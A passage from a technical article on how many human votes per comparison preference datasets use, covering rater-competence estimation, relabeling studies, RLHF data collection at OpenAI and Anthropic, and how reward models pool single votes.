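The three raters don't all have to judge the same comparisons, because the formula uses only the agreement rate between each pair. A developer can send every comparison to two raters and keep changing the pairs, which gradually yields agreement rates for the whole pool. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) handles such incomplete data by putting each worker into several different trios and combining the estimates. A second vote can therefore help the developer estimate each rater's competence, even though it adds no accuracy when the raters are equally competent and coin tosses settle ties. Once the developer knows that one rater has a competence of 0.9 and the other 0.6, the better rater's answer can settle every split, and the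 pair is right 90 percent of the time instead of the 75 percent expected with coin tosses.

The estimates can be poor when raters are weak or share few items. In the panel with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, where good weights raise accuracy by eleven percentage points, the careful rater agrees with each hurried one 58 percent of the time, and the hurried raters agree with each other 52 percent of the time. On 100 shared comparisons, an agreement rate has a sampling error of about five points. If the 52 percent is measured as 54, the formula gives the careful rater a competence of 0.78 instead of 0.9, and if it is measured as 50, the formula divides by zero. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which applies the formula to automatic labeling rules, proves an error bound that shrinks only with the square root of the number of items and grows with the fifth power of 1/edge for the weakest source.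 The bound is therefore 32 times as large when the weakest rater's competence is 0.6 instead of 0.7.

### No overlap, and errors that everyone shares

With one rater per comparison, there are no agreement rates. If the order of the responses is random, every rater, good or bad, picks the one on the left about half the time, so even a hundred thousand votes fit any level of competence equally well. EM's output does not reveal this problem. The algorithm starts from the majority vote, which here is the only vote, so every rater agrees with it every time and is estimated to be perfect.

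Comparing raters' answers to the same items cannot reveal errors that all the raters make together, because agreement is the only evidence. Suppose three raters all prefer a fluent but false answer on 10 percent of comparisons and judge the rest independently with a competence of 0.8. Each is right 72 percent of the time, but any two of them agree on 71.2 percent of comparisons, from which the formula estimates a competence of 0.83.

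The formula can also rank raters in the wrong order. Suppose a rater who spots every falsehood, but is otherwise no better than the others, replaces one of the three. The new rater is right 82 percent of the time but disagrees with the other two exactly where they are both wrong. The formula gives the new rater 0.67 and the other two 0.83, so a weighted vote would give the most accurate rater the least weight. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of this ranking. Comparisons with known answers would reveal the mistake, as long as some of them contained such falsehoods.

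Karger and colleagues point out that one can also define the right answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. An error that most of the crowd shares then counts as correct. That might suit a developer who wants to know what people prefer, but not one who needs to know whether the mixture of bleach and ammonia is safe.

### Weights based on a rater's record

Developers who have some comparisons with known answers can test their raters on them. Berend and Kontorovich (2014), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, asked how well a weighted vote performs when each rater's competence is only estimated, from k right answers out of m on such a test.

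They began with known competences, for which the best weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They showed that the error of the weighted vote depends on a sum they call the committee potential,

Φ = Σ (pᵢ − ½) ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)],

and that the error is at most e^(−Φ/2). A competent rater adds much more to Φ than a mediocre one: 0.88 at a competence of 0.9, against 0.17 at 0.7. The bound describes large panels well and small ones badly. For the panel of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it guarantees an error below 48 percent, while the true error is 9.8 percent. To promise 95 percent accuracy with raters at 0.7 it requires 36 of them, when 17 are enough.

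No rule is best in every case when competences are estimated, so Berend and Kontorovich analyzed several. If the records are long, the developer can put the observed success rate k/m into the usual formula. This is risky with short records, because a rater who gets three out of three right receives an infinite weight. A cautious alternative is the weight k/m − ½, which works with records as short as one question. But it caps each rater's weight at 0.5, so two raters who are each right 80 percent of the time outvote one who has never been wrong in a thousand questions.

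The neatest solution is to start from a prior belief about raters, expressed as α imaginary right answers and β imaginary wrong ones. The weight becomes

ln[(α + k) / (β + m − k)].

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, build a similar prior into their software for the Dawid-Skene model, partly because EM often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which they consider implausible. Their default is equivalent to adding eight imaginary answers, 60 percent of them right. With that prior, a rater who gets three out of three right has a weight of 0.89, about the same as a rater whose competence is known to be 0.71. Berend and Kontorovich proved that the rule is optimal if the prior is right, but left how often it errs as an open problem.

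They also gave a guarantee that a developer can check from the raters' records alone, without knowing their true competence. For three raters and a 5 percent limit on the chance of accepting a wrong verdict, each rater would need a record of 3,600 test questions. That is a lot of testing for a panel of three, but the guarantee covers the worst case, and much shorter records may work well.

### How many labels an item needs

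Karger and colleagues considered crowds whose members come and go, so that nobody can test them in advance. They wanted to find the smallest number of labels per item that achieves a chosen error rate ε. They describe a crowd by one number,

q = the average of (2p − 1)²,

the mean squared edge. If everyone has a competence of 0.7, q is 0.16. If 30 percent of raters are always right ("hammers") and the rest guess ("spammers"), q is 0.3.

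With a good algorithm, the number of labels needed per item grows as (1/q) × ln(1/ε), while simple majority voting can need (1/q²) × ln(1/ε). For example, if one rater in ten is a hammer and the rest are spammers, someone who can recognize hammers needs about ten votes to find one, and that hammer's vote settles the item. A majority vote needs on the order of a hundred, because the hammers' votes have to outweigh any chance imbalance in the spammers' random votes.

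These theorems describe growth rates, so they give only a wide range for a specific crowd. With q = 0.3 and a target error of 5 percent, 4 labels per item are too few for the least favorable crowd and 393 are enough. For small panels, the error in their example can be calculated exactly. Someone who knew every rater's reliability would be wrong only when all the raters on an item were spammers, and then half the time, so the error with ℓ raters is ½(1 − q)^ℓ.

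Share of wrong verdicts when 30 percent of raters are always right and 70 percent guess (own calculations):

| Raters per item | Simple majority | Every rater's reliability known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 28.2% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 23.5% | 8.4% |
| 11 | 14.9% | 1.0% |

Knowing each rater's reliability perfectly improves a three-rater panel by eleven points but does not improve a single rater's verdict. The crowd in the table is also a favorable case for reliability weights, which add nothing at any panel size if all raters are equally competent.

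To learn reliability from the votes themselves, Karger and colleagues assign items to raters at random, with ℓ raters per item and r items per rater. Their algorithm resembles Dawid and Skene's. It scores each item by adding up the votes, weighted by the raters' reliability, and scores each rater by how well the votes match the item scores. When it judges a rater's vote on an item, it leaves that vote out of the item's score, so raters cannot vouch for themselves. The method beats majority voting only when

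(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1.

With three raters per item and q = 0.3, each rater must judge at least seven items. With one rater per item, the left side of the inequality is zero however many items each rater judges. Below the threshold, Karger and colleagues found that the error grew with further iterations. A developer in that position does just as well by taking a plain majority vote.

They tried this on Mechanical Turk with a task much like a preference comparison. Workers saw one color above two others and said which of the two was closer to it, and a standard measure of color distance determined the right answer. Twenty-eight workers judged 50 such items, and the researchers then discarded answers at random to imitate smaller panels. They estimated q at about 0.175. The theory predicted that the algorithm would beat majority voting from about five labels per item, but it did so only from about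 eight, and at three it gained nothing. But with so few items, a panel of three left each worker with only five or six answers to be judged by, far below the 18 that the threshold requires at that q.

Karger and colleagues proved that sending doubtful items out again as answers come in cannot improve the rate at which the number of labels needed grows for the least favorable crowd, as long as the developer never gets the same worker twice. A developer who can identify good workers and rehire them is not bound by this limit, so they recommend building a reputation system.

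### More labels or more items

If the labels will train a model, accurate verdicts matter only because they can improve that model. The developer could spend the same money labeling new items once each, rather than labeling each item several times, and hope that the model averages out the errors. From 2008 on, researchers tested this with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and got results that seemed to conflict.

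Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, hid the known answers in 12 public datasets and simulated labelers who were right with a fixed probability. They trained decision trees, which classify an item through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and tested them on a held-out 30 percent of the data. In one comparison, unlabeled items were free. On a dataset of mushrooms, when labelers were right with probability 0.6 and there were 100 items to start from, getting more labels for the same items improved the tree more than labeling new items did. With a probability of 0.8 and 50 items, new items helped more, because relabeling soon left few errors to correct and the tree still had only 50 mushrooms to learn from.

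The benefit of extra labels also depends on how much an unlabeled item costs. When an item cost three times as much as a label and labelers were 60% accurate, five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. At those prices, an item costs eight units with five labels and four units with one, so a developer with a fixed budget gets half as many items but more accurate labels. If items were free, five labels per item would leave the developer with one fifth as many. Preference data is probably closer to the free case, since a language model can write both responses cheaply and most of the expense is the rater's time.

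The largest gains came from choosing which items to relabel. With labelers who were right 60 percent of the time, spreading extra labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7 percent over the 12 datasets. Concentrating them on items whose labels were uncertain, judging by both the votes and a trained model, gave 79.5 percent. The labelers were simulated, equally accurate and independent, and Sheng and colleagues warned that real ones would probably make correlated errors.

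Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, were more skeptical of relabeling. They also used 12 datasets and simulated labelers, but trained logistic regression, a simpler classifier that adds up weighted features. A third worker voted only if the first two disagreed. When workers were 55% accurate, relabeling worked better on the five datasets with 100 or more features, and single labels worked better on the other seven.

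Lin and colleagues explain this by how easily a classifier can memorize mistakes. Suppose a classifier has to learn that people over 65 count as senior citizens from examples that include some wrong labels. If it can only choose a cutoff age, it will choose one near 65 even when many labels are wrong, and more examples will help it find the exact age. If it can draw a separate boundary around every person, it will learn the wrong labels along with the right ones, so it benefits more from cleaner labels. In simulations with workers of accuracy 0.75 and a budget of 500 labels, logistic regression did best with one label per item, while decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers did better with several.

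This largely resolves the conflict, since Sheng and colleagues had used decision trees. When Lin and colleagues trained expressive classifiers such as decision trees on their own 12 datasets, relabeling tended to work better too, although the trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

Even for decision trees, whether relabeling or single labels work better depends on the budget. In the simulations, relabeling led at first, but single labels overtook it at about 60,000 labels when worker competence was 0.75 and at about 4,000 when it was 0.55. Single labels caught up sooner with the worse workers because a majority of three or five corrects few errors when competence is close to one half, so relabeling had a smaller advantage to begin with. In *Re-Active Learning* (2016), Lin, Mausam and Weld later designed methods for choosing, as the data comes in, between labeling a new item and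 getting another label for an old one.

### A trained model in place of a second rater

All of these experiments treated labelers as interchangeable. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, wanted to weight labelers by reliability while buying only one label per item, which the Dawid-Skene algorithm cannot do. They therefore compared each labeler's answers with a model's predictions instead of with other labelers' answers.

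The developer first trains a classifier on the raw labels and uses it to predict a label for every training item. The developer then estimates each worker's error rate from how often the worker agrees with the predictions. In the next round, a label from a worker with an estimated accuracy of 0.9 counts as 90 percent evidence for that answer and 10 percent for the other. A label from someone who guesses counts half for each and so has no influence. The classifier trains again on the weighted labels, and in the experiments two rounds were enough.

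The earlier formula for agreement explains why an imperfect model is good enough. If the model is right 85 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the workers', a worker with 0.9 accuracy agrees with it on 78 percent of items and a worker with 0.6 accuracy on 57 percent. Both percentages underestimate the workers' accuracy, but the gap between the workers is clear after a few hundred items. The method fails if the model memorizes its training labels, because it then agrees with everyone and all workers look perfect again. It also still can't detect errors that workers share. If the training votes mostly favor fluent falsehoods, the model's predictions will too, and workers who vote against those falsehoods will get lower accuracy estimates.

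Khetan and colleagues proved an upper bound on the classifier's error for a fixed total number of labels. For two categories and equally good workers, the bound is lower with one label per item once accuracy reaches 0.825. Ignoring constants, the bound at an accuracy of 0.9 is 1.56 for one label and 1.93 for three, while at 0.7 it is 6.25 for one and 4.67 for three. An upper bound need not follow the actual error closely, and in the experiments single labels did better even at accuracies much lower than 0.825. According to Khetan and colleagues, the follow-up to the 2008 study, *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (2010), had already found that repeated labels help only when worker quality is low enough.

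Their first experiment used 100 simulated workers to label CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories with 50,000 training images. One worker in five was always right and the others picked a category at random, so only about 28 percent of the labels were correct. The method still came close to a version given every worker's true error rates, and it did best when each image got only one label. Standard EM, which needs several workers to label the same image, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though the same total number of labels then covered only a fifth as many images. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated workers, one label per image again gave the lowest error.

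The test with real people used MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which workers had marked the objects they saw. With about nine workers per image, the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms) was 0.433 after majority voting, 0.447 after EM and 0.451 with the new method. Training on the correct labels gave 0.512. So when many workers labeled each image, the model's predictions added very little. When the researchers fixed the budget at 35,000 labels, collecting one label per image was again best.

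The picture experiments favor single labels more than preference data would. Random guesses among ten categories spread the errors over nine wrong answers, so the right one stands out even when most labels are wrong. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so every error falls on it. The classifier can also correct a bad label on a photograph of a dog because the photograph resembles thousands of others. Whether a reward model can do the same with one vote per comparison depends on how much the comparisons have in common.

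Later researchers kept the model of rater error more than any fixed rule about relabeling. Pullin and colleagues report that statisticians still study and use Dawid and Skene's model four decades on, and that it has many extensions. Some of these add a difficulty for each item. The 1979 model instead assumes that a rater is equally reliable on every item with the same true answer, so it treats raters' errors as independent even when a hard comparison causes several of them to err together.

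## How preference datasets settled on one to three judgments, 2019 to 2026

When OpenAI began collecting human preferences between texts, crowdsourcing researchers still disagreed about whether to buy more labels per item or to label more items. OpenAI chose to label more items. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. An appendix describes the data collection in unusual detail and includes a small test of how much two extra votes per comparison would have helped.

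### What three votes would have added in 2020

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote instructions for a larger group. They hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, gave them paid training, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the original post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. The rater then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

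Most comparisons went to a single rater, but other raters also answered 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions. The researchers used this overlap to measure agreement, show raters where they differed from others, and decide whom to let go.

Raters agreed with each other on 72 percent of comparisons in the training data. In the subset with enough shared comparisons, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the most common answer among three raters did so 77 percent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues took this as a sign that combining votes would make labels more reliable. They still usually collected one vote per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput". Panels of three would have produced a third as many comparisons from the same number of votes.

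The gain in accuracy behind the five points depends on how accurate the researchers were. If they were always right, a rater's competence was 0.72, and the formula for three independent raters predicts 81 percent, four points above the observed 77. But the researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, so they must have made mistakes too, and even a perfect rater would often have disagreed with them.

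The agreement formula from the Dawid-Skene setting can allow for this. If two equally competent researchers agree 73 percent of the time, the square of their edge is 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46, which gives an edge of 0.68 and a competence of 0.84. The 72 percent agreement between raters and researchers means that a rater's edge times a researcher's edge is 0.44. Dividing by 0.68 gives the rater an edge of 0.65, or a competence of 0.82. The majority of three such raters is right 91.8 percent of the time, and it agrees with a researcher when both are right or both are wrong:

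0.918 × 0.839 + 0.082 × 0.161 = 0.783.

The prediction is therefore 78 percent, close to the measured 77. At the same competence, two raters should agree 71 percent of the time, and the measured figure is 72.

This calculation assumes that one summary in each pair is better, that all comparisons are equally hard, and that errors are independent. It also mixes figures from different subsets. The 73 percent figure comes from comparisons between summaries by one model, and on those the raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The 73 percent figure also has a margin of four points either way. Across that range, the raters' calculated competence varies from 0.80 to 0.86, but the prediction for three raters stays between 77 and 79 percent.

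Comparisons also varied in difficulty. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest kind and 80 percent on the easiest, which corresponds to competences of 0.77 and 0.89. If raters' competence varied as much, and each kind made up half the comparisons, the variation would reduce the gain from a panel of three by only about 8 percent.

Independence matters much more, because agreement rates do not reveal shared errors. If everybody, including the researchers, were wrong on the same one comparison in ten and errors on the rest were independent, this would fit the agreement figures just as well as if all errors were independent, but the accuracy would be very different.

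Three readings of the 2020 agreement figures (own calculations; the measured agreement for three raters was 77 percent):

| Assumption | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Predicted agreement of the majority with a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers never err | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Researchers err, all errors independent | 82% | 92% | 78% |
| The same, but everyone is wrong on 10% of comparisons | 72% | 81% | 77% |

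The 2020 figures are good evidence that a second and third vote improve accuracy, but they don't show whether three votes bring it to about 80 percent or above 90. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. This suggests that many disagreements came from details one person had missed, although people can also talk each other into the same mistake.

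Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing weaker votes from the data, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence votes were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model. Leaving out raters who agreed less with others did not help either. This makes sense if even the weaker votes were right more often than wrong. On the hardest comparisons, the least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65 percent of the time, as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

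The result supports the preference for quantity only indirectly, because removing votes shrinks a dataset the developer has already paid for. A direct test of panels would keep the number of votes fixed and compare, say, 60,000 single votes with 20,000 panels of three.

### Single votes at OpenAI, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's researchers had relied on single votes a year earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize texts. Raters from the labeling company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs, because a person who has read the prompt can judge several outputs with little extra work. To measure agreement, the researchers collected answers from five different raters on each of 5 percent of the queries, and one answer on each of the rest.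 Every 100 queries therefore needed 120 answers, 25 of them for the repeated queries.

Agreement was low. The researchers chose the same output as each other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They agreed with Scale's raters on 46 percent of Reddit summaries and 38 percent of choices about cheerful style.

Ziegler and colleagues did use panels of three to evaluate the finished models, on 1,024 examples for each pair of models. In one evaluation, the majority preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one for 96 percent of Reddit posts. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the post. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If most raters used this shortcut, a second and third vote would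 only have confirmed the first. The panel measured the raters' preference quite reliably, but the researchers had not wanted a model that copied.

OpenAI then moved from summaries to the wide range of requests its customers sent. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 training prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

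Ranking reduces the work needed for each comparison but doesn't add a second opinion. If a contractor misreads the prompt, all 36 comparisons from their ranking may be wrong. The reward model also overfitted when the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one dataset as separate examples, so they trained it on all the comparisons from a prompt at once.

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, hired to check whether the results would carry over to other people, took no screening test and agreed 77.3 percent of the time. If each comparison had a right answer, and the training contractors were equally competent and made independent errors, 72.6 percent agreement corresponds to a competence of 0.84. A single vote would then be wrong one time in six, and the majority of a panel of three one time in fourteen.

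In the preprint of the InstructGPT paper, the researchers acknowledge that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor "for cost reasons", and they list this among the things they could improve in their data collection. They write that more labels per comparison could show where contractors disagree, and that in such cases the average preference may be the wrong target. For example, if a text disproportionately affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to raters from that group. The conference version omits the sentence about cost.

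According to the preprint, the team was small because that made close communication with the contractors easier. The researchers had chosen the contractors partly because their judgments on a test agreed with the researchers' own. Such a test can screen out careless people, but it also favors people who make the same mistakes as the researchers. A panel drawn from this team might therefore have been less independent than one drawn from strangers.

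### One vote by design at Anthropic

Cost and live data collection both made larger panels difficult. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected Anthropic's data through live conversations. A rater wrote a message, saw two responses, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. For the data meant to expose harmful behavior, the rater picked the more harmful response. A second rater would have had to read the conversation so far, and only one person's choice could determine how it continued.

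Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* treats as an open question whether the person who writes the prompt in this design should also judge the responses. Someone who has just stated an opinion may favor the response that flatters it. But Lambert notes that long conversations become impractical if the writer can't judge, because each one has to continue in real time. Companies that ask ordinary users to choose between two answers in a chat application also have to rely on the writer's judgment, since normally nobody else sees those answers.

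The three batches in Anthropic's dataset contain about 162,000 comparisons in total. About 20 people supplied some 80 percent of the data, a fairly small crowd given that the researchers hoped to rely on the wisdom of crowds. Anthropic selected its preferred raters mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, assuming that good writers would also be good judges.

When Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 comparisons, raters and researchers agreed on only about 63 percent, although the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. If the Anthropic researchers' competence was 0.84, like that of OpenAI's researchers in the earlier calculation, 63 percent agreement would imply that the raters' was 0.69. Three independent votes would then be right 77 percent of the time. But the raters shared at least one weakness, often preferring responses with broken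 web links, so a panel would probably have repeated that mistake.

Anthropic excluded a comparison from the dataset if the rater marked the weakest available preference. It is not clear that this filter helped, because Stiennon and colleagues had found that a reward model for summaries did better when they kept low-confidence votes.

### More votes in research datasets

University researchers had smaller budgets, and the prices they paid show why a second vote is hard to justify. In 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare responses to 10,000 instructions for *AlpacaFarm*. The paper reports a price of $300 per thousand human judgments, which implies one vote per pair. Panels of three would have raised the bill to $9,000. The researchers also used language models to simulate raters, at $12 per thousand judgments in the version used for evaluation.

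Testing the simulated raters required several human votes on each pair. According to *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the released evaluation set has 648 pairs and 2,596 votes, with exactly four votes on all but three pairs. Collecting these votes cost far less than adding votes to the much larger training set would have.

These votes also allow a rough estimate of how accurate a single crowdworker was. One person agreed with the majority of three others 66 percent of the time. If all the workers were equally competent and their errors were independent, each would be right about 74 percent of the time, and the majority of a panel of three would be right 83 percent of the time.

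Other training datasets collected several ratings for every response. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes one in which about 1,000 people in the United States scored responses for helpfulness and other qualities. Up to five people scored each response, and the developers kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. They first published only the averages and released the individual scores in a later update, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes. With so many raters, any two seldom scored many of the same responses, which makes it hard to estimate one rater's reliability from agreement with another.

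For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compared each pair of responses and marked how strongly they preferred one. The developers again kept the three closest judgments, and they dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. The validation set has 5,950 judgments for 2,017 comparisons, or just under three each. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* points out that nobody can recover the discarded judgments from the release or tell how much work went into them.

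Keeping only the three closest votes makes a panel look more certain than it was. Suppose five independent raters, each with a competence of 0.7, vote for A or B. At least three must agree, so the rule always leaves three identical votes. Their verdict matches the majority of all five and is right 83.7 percent of the time. Someone who mistook them for an ordinary panel of three would expect their unanimous verdict to be right 92.7 percent of the time. HelpSteer's raters used graded scales, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The remaining votes are also of little use for estimating competence, because the estimate depends on disagreement and the rule has removed much of it.

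MultiPref is the clearest exception to small panels. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 comparisons with four votes each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups.

*ResponseRank* treats a single vote per comparison as normal. Its experiments used one randomly chosen vote out of four for training, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", and the majority of all four only for testing.

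Researchers who need several votes per comparison have had few datasets to choose from. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required the share of people who preferred each response. Of their four datasets, one had four votes per comparison, another had three to five, and a third had a single rater for most comparisons. The judgments in the fourth came from reward models instead of people.

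### Is one to three really the usual number?

Human judgments per item in datasets from 2019 to 2025:

| Dataset | Judgments collected | Judgments kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations and summaries | One; five on 5% of queries | All | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries | One on most comparisons | All, after filtering did not help | Stiennon and colleagues |
| InstructGPT | One on most comparisons, taken from rankings | All except ties | Ouyang and colleagues |
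| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | One | All except the weakest preferences | Bai and colleagues |
| AlpacaFarm, training | One, judging by the cost | One | Dubois and colleagues |
| AlpacaFarm, evaluation | Four on 645 of 648 pairs | All | *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* |
| HelpSteer2 | Up to five per response | The three that agree most | *HelpSteer2* |
| MultiPref | Four | All | *ResponseRank* |
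| HelpSteer3 | Three to five | The three that agree most | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |

Developers of training datasets generally keep one to three votes per item, and MultiPref is the only training dataset in the table that keeps more. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AlpacaFarm team mostly used one vote, while the HelpSteer developers paid for as many as five and kept three. None of the training datasets was designed to match the formula's panel of three, in which three people vote independently and every vote counts.

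In this group, such panels are used for evaluation, as in the 2019 tests of finished models. AttributedQA, a set of 1,000 questions for testing whether sources support an AI system's answers, uses a larger panel and takes the majority vote of five people. Developers have thus often collected several votes per item for evaluation but only one for training.

The table includes only datasets whose creators described how they collected them, so it is not a random sample of the industry. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data together with its collection methods. The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences that he mentions. Data vendors' default contract terms are one obstacle, since they often forbid buyers to publish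 the data.

Outsiders also don't know how the makers of the latest models divide the work between human raters and AI systems. If an AI system makes the comparison, there may be no human raters at all. For these models, public sources don't show how many people judged a typical comparison, how many votes the developer discarded, or how often the raters agreed. The most direct evidence about the leading companies' training data still comes from the papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2019 and 2022.

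## How a reward model pools single votes across comparisons, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly collected one vote per comparison and relied on the reward model to average out the errors. A reward model uses votes on other comparisons to score the responses, whereas the Dawid-Skene method uses a rater's other answers to estimate that rater's accuracy. Pooling votes across comparisons works only to the extent that the comparisons have something in common.

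### A large jury on each feature

In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* built a reward model by adding one layer to a trained language model. The language model turns a post and its summary into a long list of numbers. The added layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The numbers work as features of the summary, such as its length or whether it mentions the main point, although in practice few of them have a meaning this clear.

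Each vote is evidence about how much weight to give the features on which the two responses differ. Suppose raters prefer a response with a worked example to one without 60 percent of the time. As with answers and dodges, a thousand comparisons with one vote each are enough to show which kind most raters favor. Condorcet's limit for large groups is relevant because a thousand people have in effect voted on whether worked examples improve a response.

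The raters have not voted a thousand times on any one comparison. Even a developer who knew the 60 percent figure exactly would predict the next rater's vote correctly only 60 percent of the time.

The features also have to vary separately. If the longer response is nearly always the more polite one too, even a large number of votes cannot show whether raters care about length or politeness. Adding a comparison between a short, polite response and a long, rude one helps distinguish the two, but a second vote on an existing comparison does not.

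### All votes or only the majority

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) worked out in *How many labelers do you have?* how much several votes per item improve a trained model. In their setup, each of n items is a list of features and receives m votes. For a comparison, the features would be the differences between the two responses' features. A weighted sum of the features gives the score difference, and raters vote as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. All raters share the same weights, and their votes on an item are independent once its features are known.

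The study compared two ways of using the votes. One trains the model on every vote separately, so an item with a two-to-one split enters the data twice with one answer and once with the other. The other trains the model only on each item's majority verdict.

Cheng and colleagues also distinguished errors in direction from errors in calibration. The ranking depends only on the direction, their term for the relative size of the weights. Doubling all the weights doubles every score difference, but the same response still comes out ahead. Calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities match how people vote, also depends on the weights' absolute size.

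With a correct model and a large number of items, the variance of the estimated direction shrinks as

1/(nm) with all votes, and 1/(n√m) with majority verdicts.

Keeping all three votes on each item cuts the variance to a third of what a single vote gives. Majority verdicts help less because they are informative only for items that are nearly tied. On a lopsided item, a large panel returns the same verdict whether 80 or 95 percent of raters prefer the response, so the developer can't infer the size of the gap from the verdict. The share of items close enough to a tie to be informative shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of raters per item.

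The √m rate applies to large panels and isn't exact for three raters. For a panel that small, one can calculate the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely one can estimate the score difference from the data.

Information about the score difference, where a single vote counts as 1 (own calculations):

| Share of raters who prefer the response | Three separate votes | Majority verdict of three |
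|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 3 | 2.18 |
| 70% | 3 | 1.97 |
| 80% | 3 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.96 |

In the last row, a majority verdict from three people is less informative about the score difference than one person's vote, even though the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time and the single voter 90 percent. A more accurate verdict can therefore be worse training data. A developer who pays for three votes and stores only the winner loses between a quarter and two thirds of the information the model could have learned from them.

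Majority verdicts also make the model overconfident. If 70 percent of raters prefer a response, a majority of a three-rater panel will prefer it 78.4 percent of the time, and a model trained on those verdicts learns a score difference of 1.29 instead of the correct 0.85. Cheng and colleagues proved that this can't be corrected afterward without knowing the panel size and how raters' votes depend on the score. Someone who has only the verdicts can't tell whether they came from panels of three raters who each had a 70 percent chance of preferring the response, or from single raters who had a 78.4 percent chance.

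The difference between training on majority verdicts and training on all the votes depends on how hard the items are. When most items are close to a tie, majority verdicts are nearly as useful. When most are easy, majority voting removes almost every contradiction from the data. The model can then keep lowering its training loss by making the score differences larger, and its estimates become unstable.

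### When the model is wrong

The advantage of keeping all votes disappears if the curve that connects scores to votes has the wrong shape. For example, suppose one rater in ten clicks at random. Even the worst response then gets about 5 percent of the votes, while the logistic curve predicts that its share falls toward zero. Cheng and colleagues found that the variance with all votes is then proportional to

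(L + V/m)/n,

where L is the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and V reflects the randomness of individual votes. Extra votes reduce V/m but leave L untouched, so beyond some panel size they hardly help. Majority verdicts keep improving at their slower rate of 1/(n√m), and with large enough panels they give the better estimate. A developer who can estimate the true curve, including each rater's reliability, gets the faster rate back.

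This sounds like an argument for panels, but it holds the number of items fixed. Suppose instead that the developer can afford N votes in total, so that n = N/m. The variance with all votes becomes proportional to

(mL + V)/N.

If the model is correct, L is zero and panel size makes no difference, but if the model is wrong, every increase in panel size makes the estimate worse. Larger panels also do worse with majority verdicts, where the variance grows roughly as √m/N. The two methods are identical with one vote per item. The result favoring majority voting is therefore useful to someone who already has large panels, but it is no reason to buy them when new items cost nothing extra.

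Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on two sets of photographs. The first had 108 pictures of two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels per picture from Mechanical Turk workers. They trained simple models on between 1 and 35 labels per picture, and training on all the labels gave fewer errors and better calibration than training on only the majority label. The second set had about 50 labels per picture, but everyone agreed on more than 80 percent of the pictures, and the methods hardly differed. The methods did differ once the researchers kept only the 441 pictures with at most 90 percent agreement.

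These experiments added labels to a fixed set of pictures, so they don't test how to allocate a fixed number of votes. They also scored the models by how well they predicted the workers' labels. If most workers mistook a bunting for a grosbeak, a model got credit for repeating the mistake. The theory also assumes many more items than features, whereas a reward model has billions of parameters. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas may fail in that setting.

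### Three thousand votes, spread out or stacked

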